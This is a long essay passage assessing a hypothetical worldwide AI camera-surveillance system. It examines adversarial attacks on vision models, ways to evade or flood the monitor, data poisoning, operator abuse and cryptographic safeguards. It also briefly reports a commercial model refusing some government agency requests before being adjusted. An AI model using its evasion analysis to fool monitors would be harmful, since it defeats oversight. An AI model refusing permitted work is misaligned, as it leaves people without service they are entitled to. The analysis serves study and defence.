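Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which led one robust network to choose one category with high confidence and a second robust network to choose another. Sixty people then chose between the same two categories. Each network's choice matched an individual person's about half the time, while the majority choice of the other people matched that person's about 86 per cent of the time.

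The figure of one half is less bad than it sounds, because the two networks always disagreed. Exactly one of them matched any given answer, so they had to average 50 per cent. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. These agreed with people 67 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81 per cent of the time. So networks that resist small alterations can still judge unusual images quite differently from people, and an attacker could look for scenes where this happens.

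### Guarantees and what they cover

Researchers have often announced defences that later turned out to be weak. According to RobustBench, defences that rely on randomness, for example, often make attacks harder to calculate without making the model much more robust. The exceptions are *certified defences*, which come with a mathematical proof that no alteration below a certain size can change the model's answer.

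One widely used method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and takes the most common classification. With two categories, the answer cannot change as long as the total size of the alteration stays below

σ × z(*p*)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p* is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning answer, and z(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a bell curve lies. The total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

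If brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and 99 per cent of the copies agree, the guarantee covers alterations up to a size of 0.58. Changing all 150,528 values by 1/255, as in the linear example, has a size of 1.52. So even with strong agreement and noise a quarter as large as the difference between black and white, the guarantee does not cover this change, which nobody could see. More noise would extend the guarantee but would also hide details such as the label on a bottle.

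Running the classifier on a hundred noisy copies also costs a hundred times as much, so the hypothetical detector would cost US$2,000 per person a year instead of US$20, and a tag's battery would drain quickly. The guarantee covers only whether the answer can change, not whether it was right to begin with. If the classifier already mistakes weapon-making for ordinary laboratory work, the proof guarantees only that it will keep making that mistake.

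### Models that describe what they see

Vision-language models have the same weakness because they also start by using a neural network to convert an image into numbers. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) tested two such models, LLaVA and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, by asking them questions about pictures altered to deceive them. Both became less accurate. Llama did worse than LLaVA on ordinary pictures but lost less accuracy on the altered ones. An operator who chose a model by its accuracy on ordinary pictures could therefore choose the one that is easier to deceive.

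Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) report in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that strong attacks reduced the performance of undefended models to near zero. When they replaced the part of the model that reads images with one trained on altered images at a very large scale, accuracy on questions about altered images was on average 11.7 per cent higher than with earlier defences. But adversarial training of a standard model, without first replacing that part, made it worse on both altered and ordinary images. So an operator could not harden a good commercial model just by adding a short round of training afterwards.

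Attackers can also make these models produce a description the attackers choose, and it may still be fluent and plausible. This would be a serious problem for the cheap design that relies on a log of captions. If the model captions preparations for an attack as "washing dishes", nothing in the log will look wrong, and rereading the log with a better language model will not help.

Both studies used fairly small models that anyone can download, and the attackers could use the models' internal calculations to design their alterations. The most capable commercial models may be harder to deceive, if only because outsiders cannot inspect their internal calculations.

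Neither study tested sound. But Goodfellow's arithmetic does not depend on pixels, and a second of speech sampled 16,000 times has 16,000 values to alter, so there is no obvious reason for audio classifiers to be immune. Image tests cannot show how vulnerable they would be to sounds played in a real room, with echoes and background noise.

### From image files to worn cameras

Most of these attackers know the model in full and can set every pixel to the exact value they want. A person wearing a tag would lack both advantages and could change only the scene in front of the camera. The angle, the light and the wearer's movements alter the image from one frame to the next, usually by much more than 1/255, and may spoil a carefully calculated change. An attacker would also have to deceive several cameras at once.

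Attempts to deceive image classifiers have succeeded in tests with real cameras, according to *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a policy report from Harvard's Belfer Center. A deception that works in one test might not work all day.

Keeping a model secret from attackers protects it only partly. Goodfellow's team altered images to deceive an ordinary network, and an adversarially trained network of the same type misclassified 19.6 per cent of them. When the team altered images to deceive the trained network, the ordinary one misclassified 40.9 per cent. An attacker could therefore practise on a similar model. Alterations carry over less well between different types of network. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reports that alterations calculated for vision transformers did not deceive residual networks, another common design, and vice versa.

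Attackers can also deceive a model without doing calculations specific to it. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models against six broad kinds of alteration, using no knowledge of how the models worked. The alterations could be visible as long as the subject stayed recognisable. The most robust model misclassified about 10 per cent of the images it had classified correctly before they were altered. On average, models trained on ten times as much data were deceived 3.2 percentage points less often, and models ten times as large 13.4 points less often. The two effects overlap because the larger models tended to have more training data.

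Six people took a version of one of these tests and stayed above 93 per cent accuracy even at the hardest level, while most of the models tested did much worse. The task was easy, with only ten categories, and six people is a very small sample, but the result agrees with the human scores on CIFAR-10.

### Many attempts, one model

A worldwide system would give attackers an unusual number of chances to learn how to deceive it. Someone could stage harmless scenes that look a little like weapon-making and notice which ones lead an officer to ask for an explanation. The feedback would be poor, since hearing nothing could mean either that the software flagged nothing or that an officer dismissed the flag. If the detector ran on the tag itself, an attacker who extracted the model could test it privately as often as they liked.

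Most people in the apocalyptic residual would presumably not have the skill or patience for this. But the system must stop all but about one of the 8,200 attempts each year. If one attacker in 1,000 found a reliable deception, about eight attacks a year would get through, even if the system stopped all the others. Attackers could also share a deception, and if every country ran the same model, that deception would work everywhere until the operators noticed.

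The high threshold that made the staffing affordable would also make deception easier. In the earlier example of a classifier with an AUC of 0.99, operators flagged only 1 per cent of dangerous windows and relied on 15 hours of visible preparation to give them enough chances to catch an attacker. Under the bell-curve model, that classifier scores dangerous footage 3.3 standard deviations higher than harmless footage on average. Lowering the dangerous scores by about 0.76 standard deviations would leave them well above the harmless average, but would cut the chance of a flag from 1 per cent per window to 0.1 per cent. The attacker would then have about a 41 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed. If all 8,200 attackers lowered their scores this much, about 3,300 attacks a year would succeed instead of one.

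On the other hand, a long project gives the deception more opportunities to fail. Suppose the classifier normally flags half of all dangerous windows and the deception works in 99 per cent of them. Over 15 hours, the attacker would have about a 99 per cent chance of triggering at least one flag, provided the failures were independent. The system is hardest to deceive when it has a sensitive threshold and the weapon is slow to make, but a sensitive threshold also requires a large number of reviewers.

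### What reviewers never see

People often recognise altered images that defeat the software, but in the two-stage design they see only the clips it flags. Human review therefore can't catch a deception that stops the software from flagging a clip, even if an officer might have recognised the scene at once.

Human review can correct many of the software's false alarms but not its misses, because officers see only the footage it flags. If deception hides half of all attacks from the software, even perfect officers can catch only the other half. Better training, shorter shifts or Bostrom's panel of a hundred citizens would not change that.

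Having people watch all the footage first would avoid this but defeat the purpose of the software. Watching 8.2 billion live feeds around the clock in eight-hour shifts would take 24.6 billion reviewers, three times the world's population.

Undetected attacks could also make later versions of the software worse. The Belfer Center report distinguishes altering a model's input from *poisoning*, which means corrupting the data it is trained on. If operators retrain the classifier on recent footage and treat everything unflagged as harmless, each preparation the classifier missed becomes an example of normal behaviour. One person's footage would make little difference among billions of feeds. It could matter more for a rare activity such as advanced laboratory work, because the software would have few other examples.

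### Varied models and secrecy

Operators could make deception harder by using several models of different types and flagging a clip if any model classified it as suspicious. The results for transformers and residual networks suggest this could work better than several copies of one design. Goodfellow's team found that averaging the answers of several models gave little protection, and that different models often misclassified the same altered image. These findings are compatible if models with similar designs share more weaknesses.

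If either of two models could send a clip to review, false alarms would at most double, to a level that about 148,000 reviewers could handle, though the analysis would also cost more. An attacker would have to deceive both models at once, which is harder but not impossible for someone who has copies of both. In a cascade, the cheap detector and the costly model must both flag a clip before anyone sees it, so the attacker needs to deceive only one of them, probably the cheap one.

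The operators could also rotate models without warning. Suppose they used ten in turn and a deception worked perfectly against nine. Over 15 hours of preparation, the tenth model would examine about 90 of the dangerous windows. Even if it flagged only 1 per cent of them, the chance of at least one flag would be about 60 per cent. Rotation would help much less against a weapon that takes a few minutes to make, since the attacker might face only one model.

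Malik and colleagues provide some evidence that secrecy helps. They gave an attacker full knowledge of a standard vision-language model but not of the random changes that the user made to each image before giving it to the model. These changes raised the model's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of specially hardened models, with little loss on ordinary images. This would be a cheap improvement for the Panopticon. However, an attacker who learned what kinds of random change to expect could design an alteration to survive most of them.

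Such a secret would be hard to keep for years with thousands of engineers working on the system and billions of people wearing its devices, though encrypting the model on each tag might help. Secrecy would also make the software harder for outsiders to inspect, and Garfinkel counted easy inspection among the advantages of automation. The operators could preserve much of the benefit of both secrecy and inspection by publishing the code and keeping only the daily choice of models secret.

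### Alarms for tampering

Another defence, which Bunzel mentions, is to run a detector before or alongside the classifier to flag inputs that appear adversarial. An ordinary kitchen should rarely contain anything designed to confuse a neural network, so such a flag might be more informative than a flag for weapon-making.

The detector is another classifier, however, with its own false alarms and weaknesses. At one false alarm per million windows, it would add 11.8 million alarms a day and double the number of reviewers needed. Dirt, damage or unusual lighting would make some footage look altered. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to deceive both it and the main model.

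Many people would have reasons to hide from the cameras that are unrelated to mass destruction. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out that a facial recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. If one person in 10,000 tried to deceive the Panopticon to protect their privacy, there would be 820,000 of them, a hundred for every attacker. Even if an alarm detected tampering perfectly, attackers would cause only 1 per cent of its alerts.

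That would still be thousands of times better than the precision of the ordinary flags in the earlier example, and officers could watch these people more closely. But the authorities would mostly be investigating people who wanted to be left alone. Albert and colleagues describe how this contest can escalate as dissidents evade one method of recognition, the state strengthens it, the dissidents find another way round, and the state eventually turns to more invasive monitoring. Better defences against attackers would also work against dissidents.

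### Random audits

Reviewers can see directly what the software misses only by watching footage it did not flag. If they watched a random 1 per cent of all footage at normal speed, about 246 million reviewers would need to be on duty each day. Allowing for weekends and holidays as before, and assuming US$50,000 per employee, this would cost about US$20 trillion a year, or 16 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates. A stranger would be watching the average person for about 14 minutes a day.

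For weapons that take many hours to make, such an audit could almost replace the software. Someone with 15 hours of visible preparation would have a 99.988 per cent chance of appearing in the audit at least once. If reviewers missed 30 per cent of the dangerous clips, about 15 attackers a year would get past them. For a weapon that takes one minute to make, the chance of being seen would be 1 per cent, and the reviewer would probably be too late to stop the attack.

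A much smaller audit could measure the software's mistakes without trying to catch every attacker. Checking one minute of footage in a million would take about 24,600 reviewers. If all 8,200 attackers each spent 15 hours on visible preparations and the software missed every one, a year's sample would include about seven minutes of those preparations among 4.3 billion harmless minutes. The low-prevalence effect would be extreme, and most clips would take more than a minute to judge.

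Finding even one of those seven clips could be very useful, because the operators could study the deception and retrain the software against it. But an audit that found nothing would not prove that no deception had occurred. The reviewers might have failed to recognise the preparations, or the sample might have missed them. If each attack were visible for only one minute, the sample would include one about every 120 years.

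Choosing footage more carefully would help. The high confidence of deceived networks suggests that many successful deceptions would score far below the threshold, so checking clips that scored just below it would miss them. Choosing footage of people with access to dangerous equipment seems better. In the earlier example, 10 million people did work that resembled weapon-making. Watching a random 1 per cent of an eight-hour working day for all of them would take 100,000 reviewers, which is affordable, and a stranger would watch each person for about five minutes a day. The reviewers would have to be specialists. The audit would cover licensed scientists, whose footage is the hardest to classify, but not someone working in secret at home.

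### False alarms on purpose

Attackers could also try to make the software flag too much. The Belfer Center report describes this as a way to make operators lose faith in a system and perhaps switch it off. Frustrating alarms can have this effect even without an attack, as when Transport for London switched off its litter detector.

Causing false alarms deliberately takes far less skill than evasion, because a person can keep trying until one attempt works, while evasion must succeed for as long as the preparations last. The system would already produce 11.8 million false alarms a day, and about 1.2 million people could double that load by causing ten more each. That is one person in 7,000, which a popular protest against the system could easily reach. The earlier calculation showed that doubling the load throughout one shift would make some clips wait more than seven hours. The small pools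 of specialists would be easier to overwhelm than the general pool, and a group planning an attack would need only a short delay if its weapon was quick to make.

Operators could merge repeated flags on the same person into one case, so that ten alarms would take little more time to review than one. They could also keep some reviewers in reserve and put the highest-scoring clips first in the queue. These measures would help against a protest, but an attacker might deliberately trigger harmless alarms until officers stopped taking flags on that person seriously. Punishing false alarms would deter some people, but officers would have to tell a deliberate imitation of weapon-making from an innocent hobby.

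Raising the threshold until the queue disappeared, as Cannes did after its film festival, would let some attackers go unnoticed without having to deceive the classifier, because their footage would normally have scored just above the old threshold. It would still be the most tempting response, since reviewers would catch up and managers would see fewer alarms.

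## Misuse by those who run the system, and designs meant to prevent it

The people who run the system could turn its cameras on anyone they disliked, a separate risk from the deceived classifiers and overloaded reviewers that would trouble even honest operators. Bostrom acknowledges that better social control could help despotic regimes survive rebellions, and that an intolerant majority could use surveillance to impose its views.

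### Expansion to lesser offences

Once the system exists, its operators can make it look for another offence with little extra work, because the software already examines every minute of footage. With a vision-language model, they might only have to add a sentence to the prompt.

They would also have good reasons to add it. Homicide kills roughly 450,000 people a year, or about 1,200 a day, compared with 22 attack preparations a day in the earlier example. A government would struggle to explain to a victim's family that its software had analyzed footage of the murderer's preparations but was not set to flag them. The same argument applies to rape and kidnapping, and it is hard to say where it stops.

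Attackers are so rare that a reviewer would see a real case about once in 15 years. This adds to the pressure to use the system for other purposes, because a ministry defending a trillion-dollar budget would want other successes to point to. Bostrom's argument that the system could pay for itself relies on its use against ordinary crime.

Surveillance has already spread to minor offences. Garfinkel mentions Chinese provinces where cameras with facial recognition identify jaywalkers and fine them automatically. Surveillance can also expand without anyone breaking the rules. France's parliament voted to extend the use of camera software from large events to other exposed places.

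Adding other offences could also make the system worse at its original task. If the operators added nine kinds of offence, each with one false alarm per million windows, the stations would need 740,000 reviewers on duty instead of 74,000. Only a tenth of the flags would be for mass destruction, and reviewers used to seeing burglaries might be slower to recognise them.

### Self-censorship

People who believe that everything they say is recorded may express only safe opinions, even if no official ever misuses the footage, because they think someone might.

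The best-known evidence comes from studies of what people read and searched for online after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). The legal scholar Jonathon Penney reported in 2016 that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism after the revelations. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Nearly all of this reading and searching was presumably lawful.

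Neither study was an experiment, so other changes in the news could explain part of the decline. Both measured reactions to surveillance that people had only read about. A camera around the neck would constantly remind people that they were being watched, so the effect could be much larger, though people might get used to it.

The effect would probably be strongest among the people the software flagged most. In the earlier example of clustered false alarms, 10 million people whose work resembled weapon-making each triggered more than one false alarm a day. Some of them would choose other work, including people developing vaccines against engineered pathogens, so the system could weaken one of the defences against the attack it was meant to prevent.

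### Dissent, and a regime nobody can remove

A system that could find people planning to destroy a city could also find people planning a strike, a protest or a coup if its operators changed the description of what to flag. All of these people usually have to meet in small groups before the authorities notice.

A system far too inaccurate for its official purpose could still work well as a tool of repression. Dissenters are much easier to detect than attackers because dissent is common, people talk about it, and the software would have plenty of past examples to learn from. Suppose 1 per cent of the population opposes a ruler, and a classifier with an AUC of 0.99 judges each person once. If it is set to catch 90 per cent of the opponents, about three in ten of the people it flags will be real opponents, compared with two in a million for attackers. A ruler who doesn't mind arresting innocent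 people could readily accept that error rate. The ruler also wouldn't need to stop 99.988 per cent of the opposition, since arresting half of its organisers might be enough.

The system could also keep a bad government in power indefinitely. Dictatorships often end because officers defect, crowds gather or exiles organise abroad, and all of these would be harder under constant surveillance. If the system covered the world, exiles would have nowhere to go. Bostrom writes that if a bad enough ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", since the regime might never allow the experiments that would show a better way.

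Even a small annual risk matters for a system meant to be permanent. If such a ruler has a 1 per cent chance of taking control each year, the chance over a century is 63 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it is about 10 per cent. Some countries are already dictatorships, and they might receive the tags immediately, because Bostrom's argument about pathogens applies to every state.

### Abuse by insiders

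Smaller abuses can happen without a change of government. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told a US senator that his office had confirmed 12 cases of deliberate misuse of surveillance powers since 2003. In one case, an employee used his first day with access to search for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend. Several cases were discovered only because the employees confessed, so the true number was probably higher.

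Bostrom's design should make this kind of abuse harder. The software chooses which clips an officer sees, so an officer could not simply look up a former partner. Other software and supervisors would also watch what the officer did. Engineers with direct access to the stored footage would be harder to control. This monitoring would not help if the people giving the orders misused the system, because the officers would then be following the rules.

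### Fewer people who could refuse

Rulers have traditionally needed many people to watch everybody else. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in a country of 16 million, or one for every 180 people, as well as a large network of informers. The ruler has to pay these people and keep them loyal. They also have friends and relatives among those they watch, and some of them may warn a target, leak documents or refuse an order.

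In the earlier example, the Panopticon needed about 120,000 employees for the whole world, or one for every 68,000 people. At that rate, a country the size of East Germany would need about 235. That may be enough people to protect the public from the software's mistakes, as human review is supposed to do, but a ruler could probably fill all 235 jobs with loyal supporters who might go along with misuse.

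A smaller staff is less likely to include someone who will expose an abuse. If each employee independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing one in a given year, somebody among 91,000 employees would almost certainly do so. Among 235 employees, the chance would be about 2 per cent. The Stasi kept many secrets despite its size, so this calculation overstates the protection a large staff gives. Still, a few hundred people are much easier to select and supervise than tens of thousands.

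If AI replaced the remaining officers, the ruler would need only some engineers and enough police to make arrests. In a note, Bostrom imagines that AI could replace the police too, while robots did most other work. A ruler could then kill a large part of the population without causing a revolt or ruining the economy. Bostrom adds that such a ruler would have less reason to do so, because the AI police would already keep the regime safe and automation would make everyone cheap to support. The regime would still be impossible to remove.

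Bostrom's panel of a hundred citizens would bring outsiders back into the process. If clips of union meetings started to appear, many panelists would notice and some would tell others. But the panel would only work as a safeguard if the operators could not send footage anywhere else.

### Contracts and laws

AI suppliers can also refuse to let their systems be used for mass surveillance, and a dispute in the United States has tested how much this achieves. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had been using Anthropic's language model Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on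 Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that the law had not kept up with AI. US agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The Department of War's spokesman said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and called it illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Both could be sincere if they define "mass surveillance" differently, most obviously on whether it includes the analysis of purchased records.

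After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. In August 2026 the California court ruled that this was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting in September. That case concerned a designation under a different statute, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

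The appeals judges split two to one. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case. In November, the administration asked the court not to rehear it, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The case is about how the government treated a supplier, so a final ruling may do little to clarify which kinds of surveillance are legal.

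For the Panopticon, the technical facts of the case matter more than who wins it. The California court found that the restriction on surveillance existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce it through the software and could not directly see how the department used the model. The government version of Claude recorded risk scores for requests, but Anthropic had no access to them. Hegseth also told the company that the department had many other suppliers. One company's refusal therefore has little effect unless its competitors refuse too.

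EFF supported Anthropic but objected to leaving such limits to companies. In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Homeland Security News Wire), EFF analyst Matthew Guariglia argues that Congress should protect privacy by law so that the public doesn't depend on private negotiations between an AI company and the military.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the police from using real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places. The exceptions are finding particular victims or missing people, preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, and locating suspects in certain serious crimes. Even then, national law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must approve it. In an emergency, the police can start first but must apply for approval within 24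 hours.

Permanently identifying everyone in case somebody has a dangerous plan would not fit these exceptions. But the ban might not stop the Panopticon, because the ban covers identification, and Bostrom's software could classify what people do without knowing who they are, as the French camera software does. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government could easily describe preventing mass destruction as national security.

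### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom answers that his argument supports giving states only the capacity to suppress, very reliably, activities that "a very large supermajority of the population" strongly condemns. Almost everyone opposes destroying cities, but a protest or an unusual religion has at least some supporters, so the argument gives no reason to suppress those.

This fairly describes what his argument justifies, but it doesn't limit what the cameras can do. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in homes that officials could switch on only with a warrant. Sanchez warned that even if officials obeyed the law for years, the system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands. A supermajority is also a poor guide to what should be suppressed, since large majorities have at times strongly condemned homosexuality and minority religions.

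Bostrom's other reply is that a reliable system takes years to build, so waiting for proof of a dangerous technology may mean starting too late. He argues that a careful project begun in calm times might even reduce the risk of tyranny, by making a hasty project during a crisis unnecessary. Even if the risk did rise, he thinks it might be worth accepting for protection against mass destruction.

Bostrom concedes that the standby system he suggests would create a means of "turnkey totalitarianism". It would also be difficult to make the system reliable without using it. The operators would need to analyse a great deal of real footage to measure false alarms or adjust the software, and officers would need practice. A system that had been idle for ten years might fail in the first days of an emergency.

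Tabarrok argues that a government with this much power would itself create catastrophic risk, and that free societies with rapid technological progress are better at finding defences. There is some historical support for his view, since several governments in the twentieth century killed millions of their own citizens and no private attacker has killed nearly as many people. But no private attacker has yet had a weapon like easy nukes, so the comparison cannot show which danger would be greater after such a weapon was discovered.

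Whether to build the system depends on how much it would reduce the chance of devastation and how much it would increase the chance of permanent tyranny, weighted by how bad each would be. Neither Bostrom nor his critics estimate the increase in the chance of tyranny. The protective designs are meant to limit that increase. Bostrom calls their aim "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before the system can operate and each official receives only the information they need.

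### Software as a screen

Like Garfinkel's bomb-sniffing dog, the Panopticon's classifier would keep officers from seeing most harmless material. This filtering needs no extra computing, because the system has to run a classifier anyway.

Garfinkel also mentions another advantage of the dog, which is that the bag's owner can see that the police used one and hear whether it barked, so the police can't easily lie about it. Someone wearing a tag would not know when the software flagged them. The tag could show a light, but this would warn attackers and help them learn how to avoid detection. A notice sent a month later would be safer, and the average person would receive one every two years.

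AI screening does not stop whoever controls the servers from watching all the footage, because it is available there in readable form. It also does not stop them from changing what the AI flags, and the people being filmed would not see any difference.

### Classifying without seeing the footage

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In *Safe crime detection*, Trask (2017) proposed using it to build encrypted neural networks that would detect crimes while keeping innocent people's data private. He built a prototype that classified spam.

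The easiest case is the linear classifier described earlier, with inputs *x* and weights *w*. In some encryption schemes, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum. Raising an encrypted weight to the power *x* then gives the encryption of *w* times *x*, so

Enc(w₁)^x₁ × Enc(w₂)^x₂ = Enc(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

If the authorities send encrypted weights to a tag, the tag can calculate an encrypted score from its own footage. For example, weights of 3 and −2 and inputs of 5 and 4 give an encrypted 7 (3 × 5 − 2 × 4). Only the authorities have the key to read the score. They see no footage at this stage, and the wearer learns neither the weights nor the score. An attacker who took the tag apart could therefore no longer use it to test which disguises worked.

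The main obstacle is cost. Neural networks need some steps other than multiplication and addition, and these are slow under encryption. Slowdowns of a thousandfold or more are common. The cheap detector in the earlier example cost US$20 per person a year. If encryption made it seven times as expensive, it would use up Bostrom's entire US$140. A thousandfold increase would bring the worldwide bill to US$164 trillion a year, which is more than world GDP at market exchange rates. Detecting spam is much easier because an email contains far less data than a minute of video.

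Encryption also makes misuse harder to see. If an update replaced weights for detecting weapon-making with weights for detecting the organising of strikes, the wearer could not tell. If the authorities demanded a clip because its score was high, the wearer could not check the score.

### Splitting the data among several parties

*Secure multiparty computation* lets several organisations calculate a result together without seeing each other's data. One method splits each number into random shares. To hide the number 7 from three organisations, a program could give them one share each: 52, 81 and 74. These add up to 207, and the last two digits of the total give the hidden number. Someone with only two of the shares learns nothing about the 7. If the program also splits a 5 into 13, 40 and 52, each organisation can add its own two shares, which gives 65, 121 and 126. These add up to 312, so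 the answer is 12, and none of the three organisations has seen the 7 or the 5.

Garfinkel gives the example of police who know that the same person robbed three banks and want to find out whose phone was near all three. They could collect tens of thousands of phone mast records, listing the phones near each bank, and compare them. If they instead used a method published in 2014, they would learn only the names that appear on all three lists. Garfinkel also describes a 2015 method for finding companies whose tax records don't match, and he believes the Estonian government has used it.

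The few names revealed may still belong to innocent people. Suppose each of three masts recorded 1 per cent of a city's 2 million residents, independently of the others. About two residents would appear on all three lists by chance. The encryption protects everyone else, but it can't show whether either of those two robbed a bank.

The Panopticon could split everybody's footage into three shares, held by a court, a privacy regulator and the police. Nobody could view the footage without combining all three shares, so one honest organisation could block an improper search. But a ruler who appointed the heads of all three organisations could view everything. Placing the shares in rival countries would make that harder, but any of those countries could then stop the system during an emergency by withholding its share.

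The amount of computing and communication needed depends on the question. Comparing lists takes fairly little. Addition needs no communication, as the example shows, but multiplication does, and a neural network may perform billions of multiplications for each frame. Running one on shares of live video from 8.2 billion people would far exceed Bostrom's budget. Splitting only the key that unlocks flagged clips would cost very little, but the tags would then have to analyse the footage themselves. Otherwise, the operators of the central servers could still view it.

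### Proving that an approved procedure was followed

Joshua Kroll's work, which Garfinkel summarises, addresses the danger that operators secretly change the procedure. It uses *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let one party prove to another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In the Panopticon, a court or parliamentary committee could inspect and approve the classifier. The operators would then publish a *commitment*, a short code calculated from the classifier that reveals nothing useful about it but would not match a different one. With each flag, the operators would publish a proof that the committed classifier had produced it. Anyone could check the proof, and the classifier's details would stay hidden from attackers. Garfinkel adds that operators could prove that a program has certain formal properties, such as fairness by some mathematical definition.

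Producing such proofs for a neural network takes far more computation than running it, but flags are rare. At one false alarm per million windows, the operators would need about 11.8 million proofs a day. If each proof took a thousand times as much computation as classifying the window, the total computation would rise by only 0.1 per cent, and if it took a million times as much, the total would double.

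These proofs would cover only what the operators chose to submit. The operators could secretly run a second classifier on the same footage. To prevent this, the designers could combine the methods. Each clip would stay encrypted, and several organisations would hold parts of the key and release them only for a clip with a valid proof. A government that wanted to look for strikers would then have to get a program for finding them approved or persuade all the organisations to break the rules.

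Relying on these proofs would be considerably better than trusting the operators. But they would not prevent parliament from voting to add a new offence, as the French parliament might, because they would still be valid after the change.

### Language models as gatekeepers

Ozzie Gooen, a researcher on forecasting and decision-making tools, has proposed putting a language model between sensitive data and the people who want to use it. The model reads the data and releases only what a written policy allows. For example, an officer might ask whether a person growing bacteria has a licence for that work. The model could check the footage and records and answer yes without the officer ever seeing the person's home.

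This hides the footage from the officer and is much cheaper than the cryptographic methods. Having the model read 10,000 tokens for each of the 11.8 million daily alarms would cost about US$13 million a year at the Flash-Lite price. The model can also answer questions that no one could turn into an exact search, such as whether an explanation sounds plausible.

The gatekeeper model gives no mathematical guarantee. An attacker could deceive it, and an officer could ask a hundred narrow questions whose answers together describe someone's whole life. The data is also readable on the computer that runs the model, so the people who control that computer could bypass the gatekeeper.

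The people who run the system could also change its policy or replace the model. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The California court's order describes how Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. That correction was reasonable, but it shows that the people who control a model can end its refusals whenever they want, which is harder to do with a human officer who refuses an order.

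### Watching materials and equipment

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested a different compromise in *Surveil things, not people* (2018). He divides technology into "heavy" and "light". Light technology is roughly what an individual or small group could easily obtain in 2017, with some exceptions for dangerous items, and people could use it without being watched. Nobody could have unmonitored access to heavy technology, and its users would not be allowed to cause unacceptable destruction with it or use it to undermine the enforcement of these rules.

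Monitoring only such equipment would intrude less on privacy, since most people would spend little time near it. It would also produce fewer false alarms. If the dangerous work required equipment found only in 100,000 laboratories, each with ten cameras, there would be a million cameras to monitor. At one false alarm per million windows, they would produce 1,440 false alarms a day, which nine reviewers could handle. If all 22 daily attack preparations took place there and the software caught them, about 1.5 per cent of the flags would be correct. That is slightly better than Bostrom's figure of a hundred innocent people for every plotter, and several thousand times better than watching everyone.

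A ruler would also gain much less from a million cameras in laboratories than from cameras in every home. Operators could still steal research or harass scientists they disliked, so the protective designs would still be useful. Encryption would also cost less with so few cameras.

Keeping records of sales, as in the earlier proposal modelled on gun dealers, is even less intrusive because it involves no filming. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that people would not need their own synthesis machines. A buyer could divide an order among several companies, so the companies would have to compare their records. Secure multiparty computation suits this comparison because the task resembles the search for the bank robber.

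Both approaches depend on every country applying them. Bostrom notes that attackers can already look for places with weaker controls on dangerous biological materials. He adds that existing controls focus on samples of microorganisms, while information and technology are becoming the greater concern.

His main objection, as with easy nukes, is that the ingredients may already be everywhere. A government could ban glass production and confiscate window panes, but pieces of glass would remain scattered across the landscape. People would hide batteries before the police could collect them, and no society could give up metal. In Christiano's terms, light technology would be enough to destroy a city. The authorities would then have to classify ordinary household objects as heavy and watch nearly everyone who owned them.
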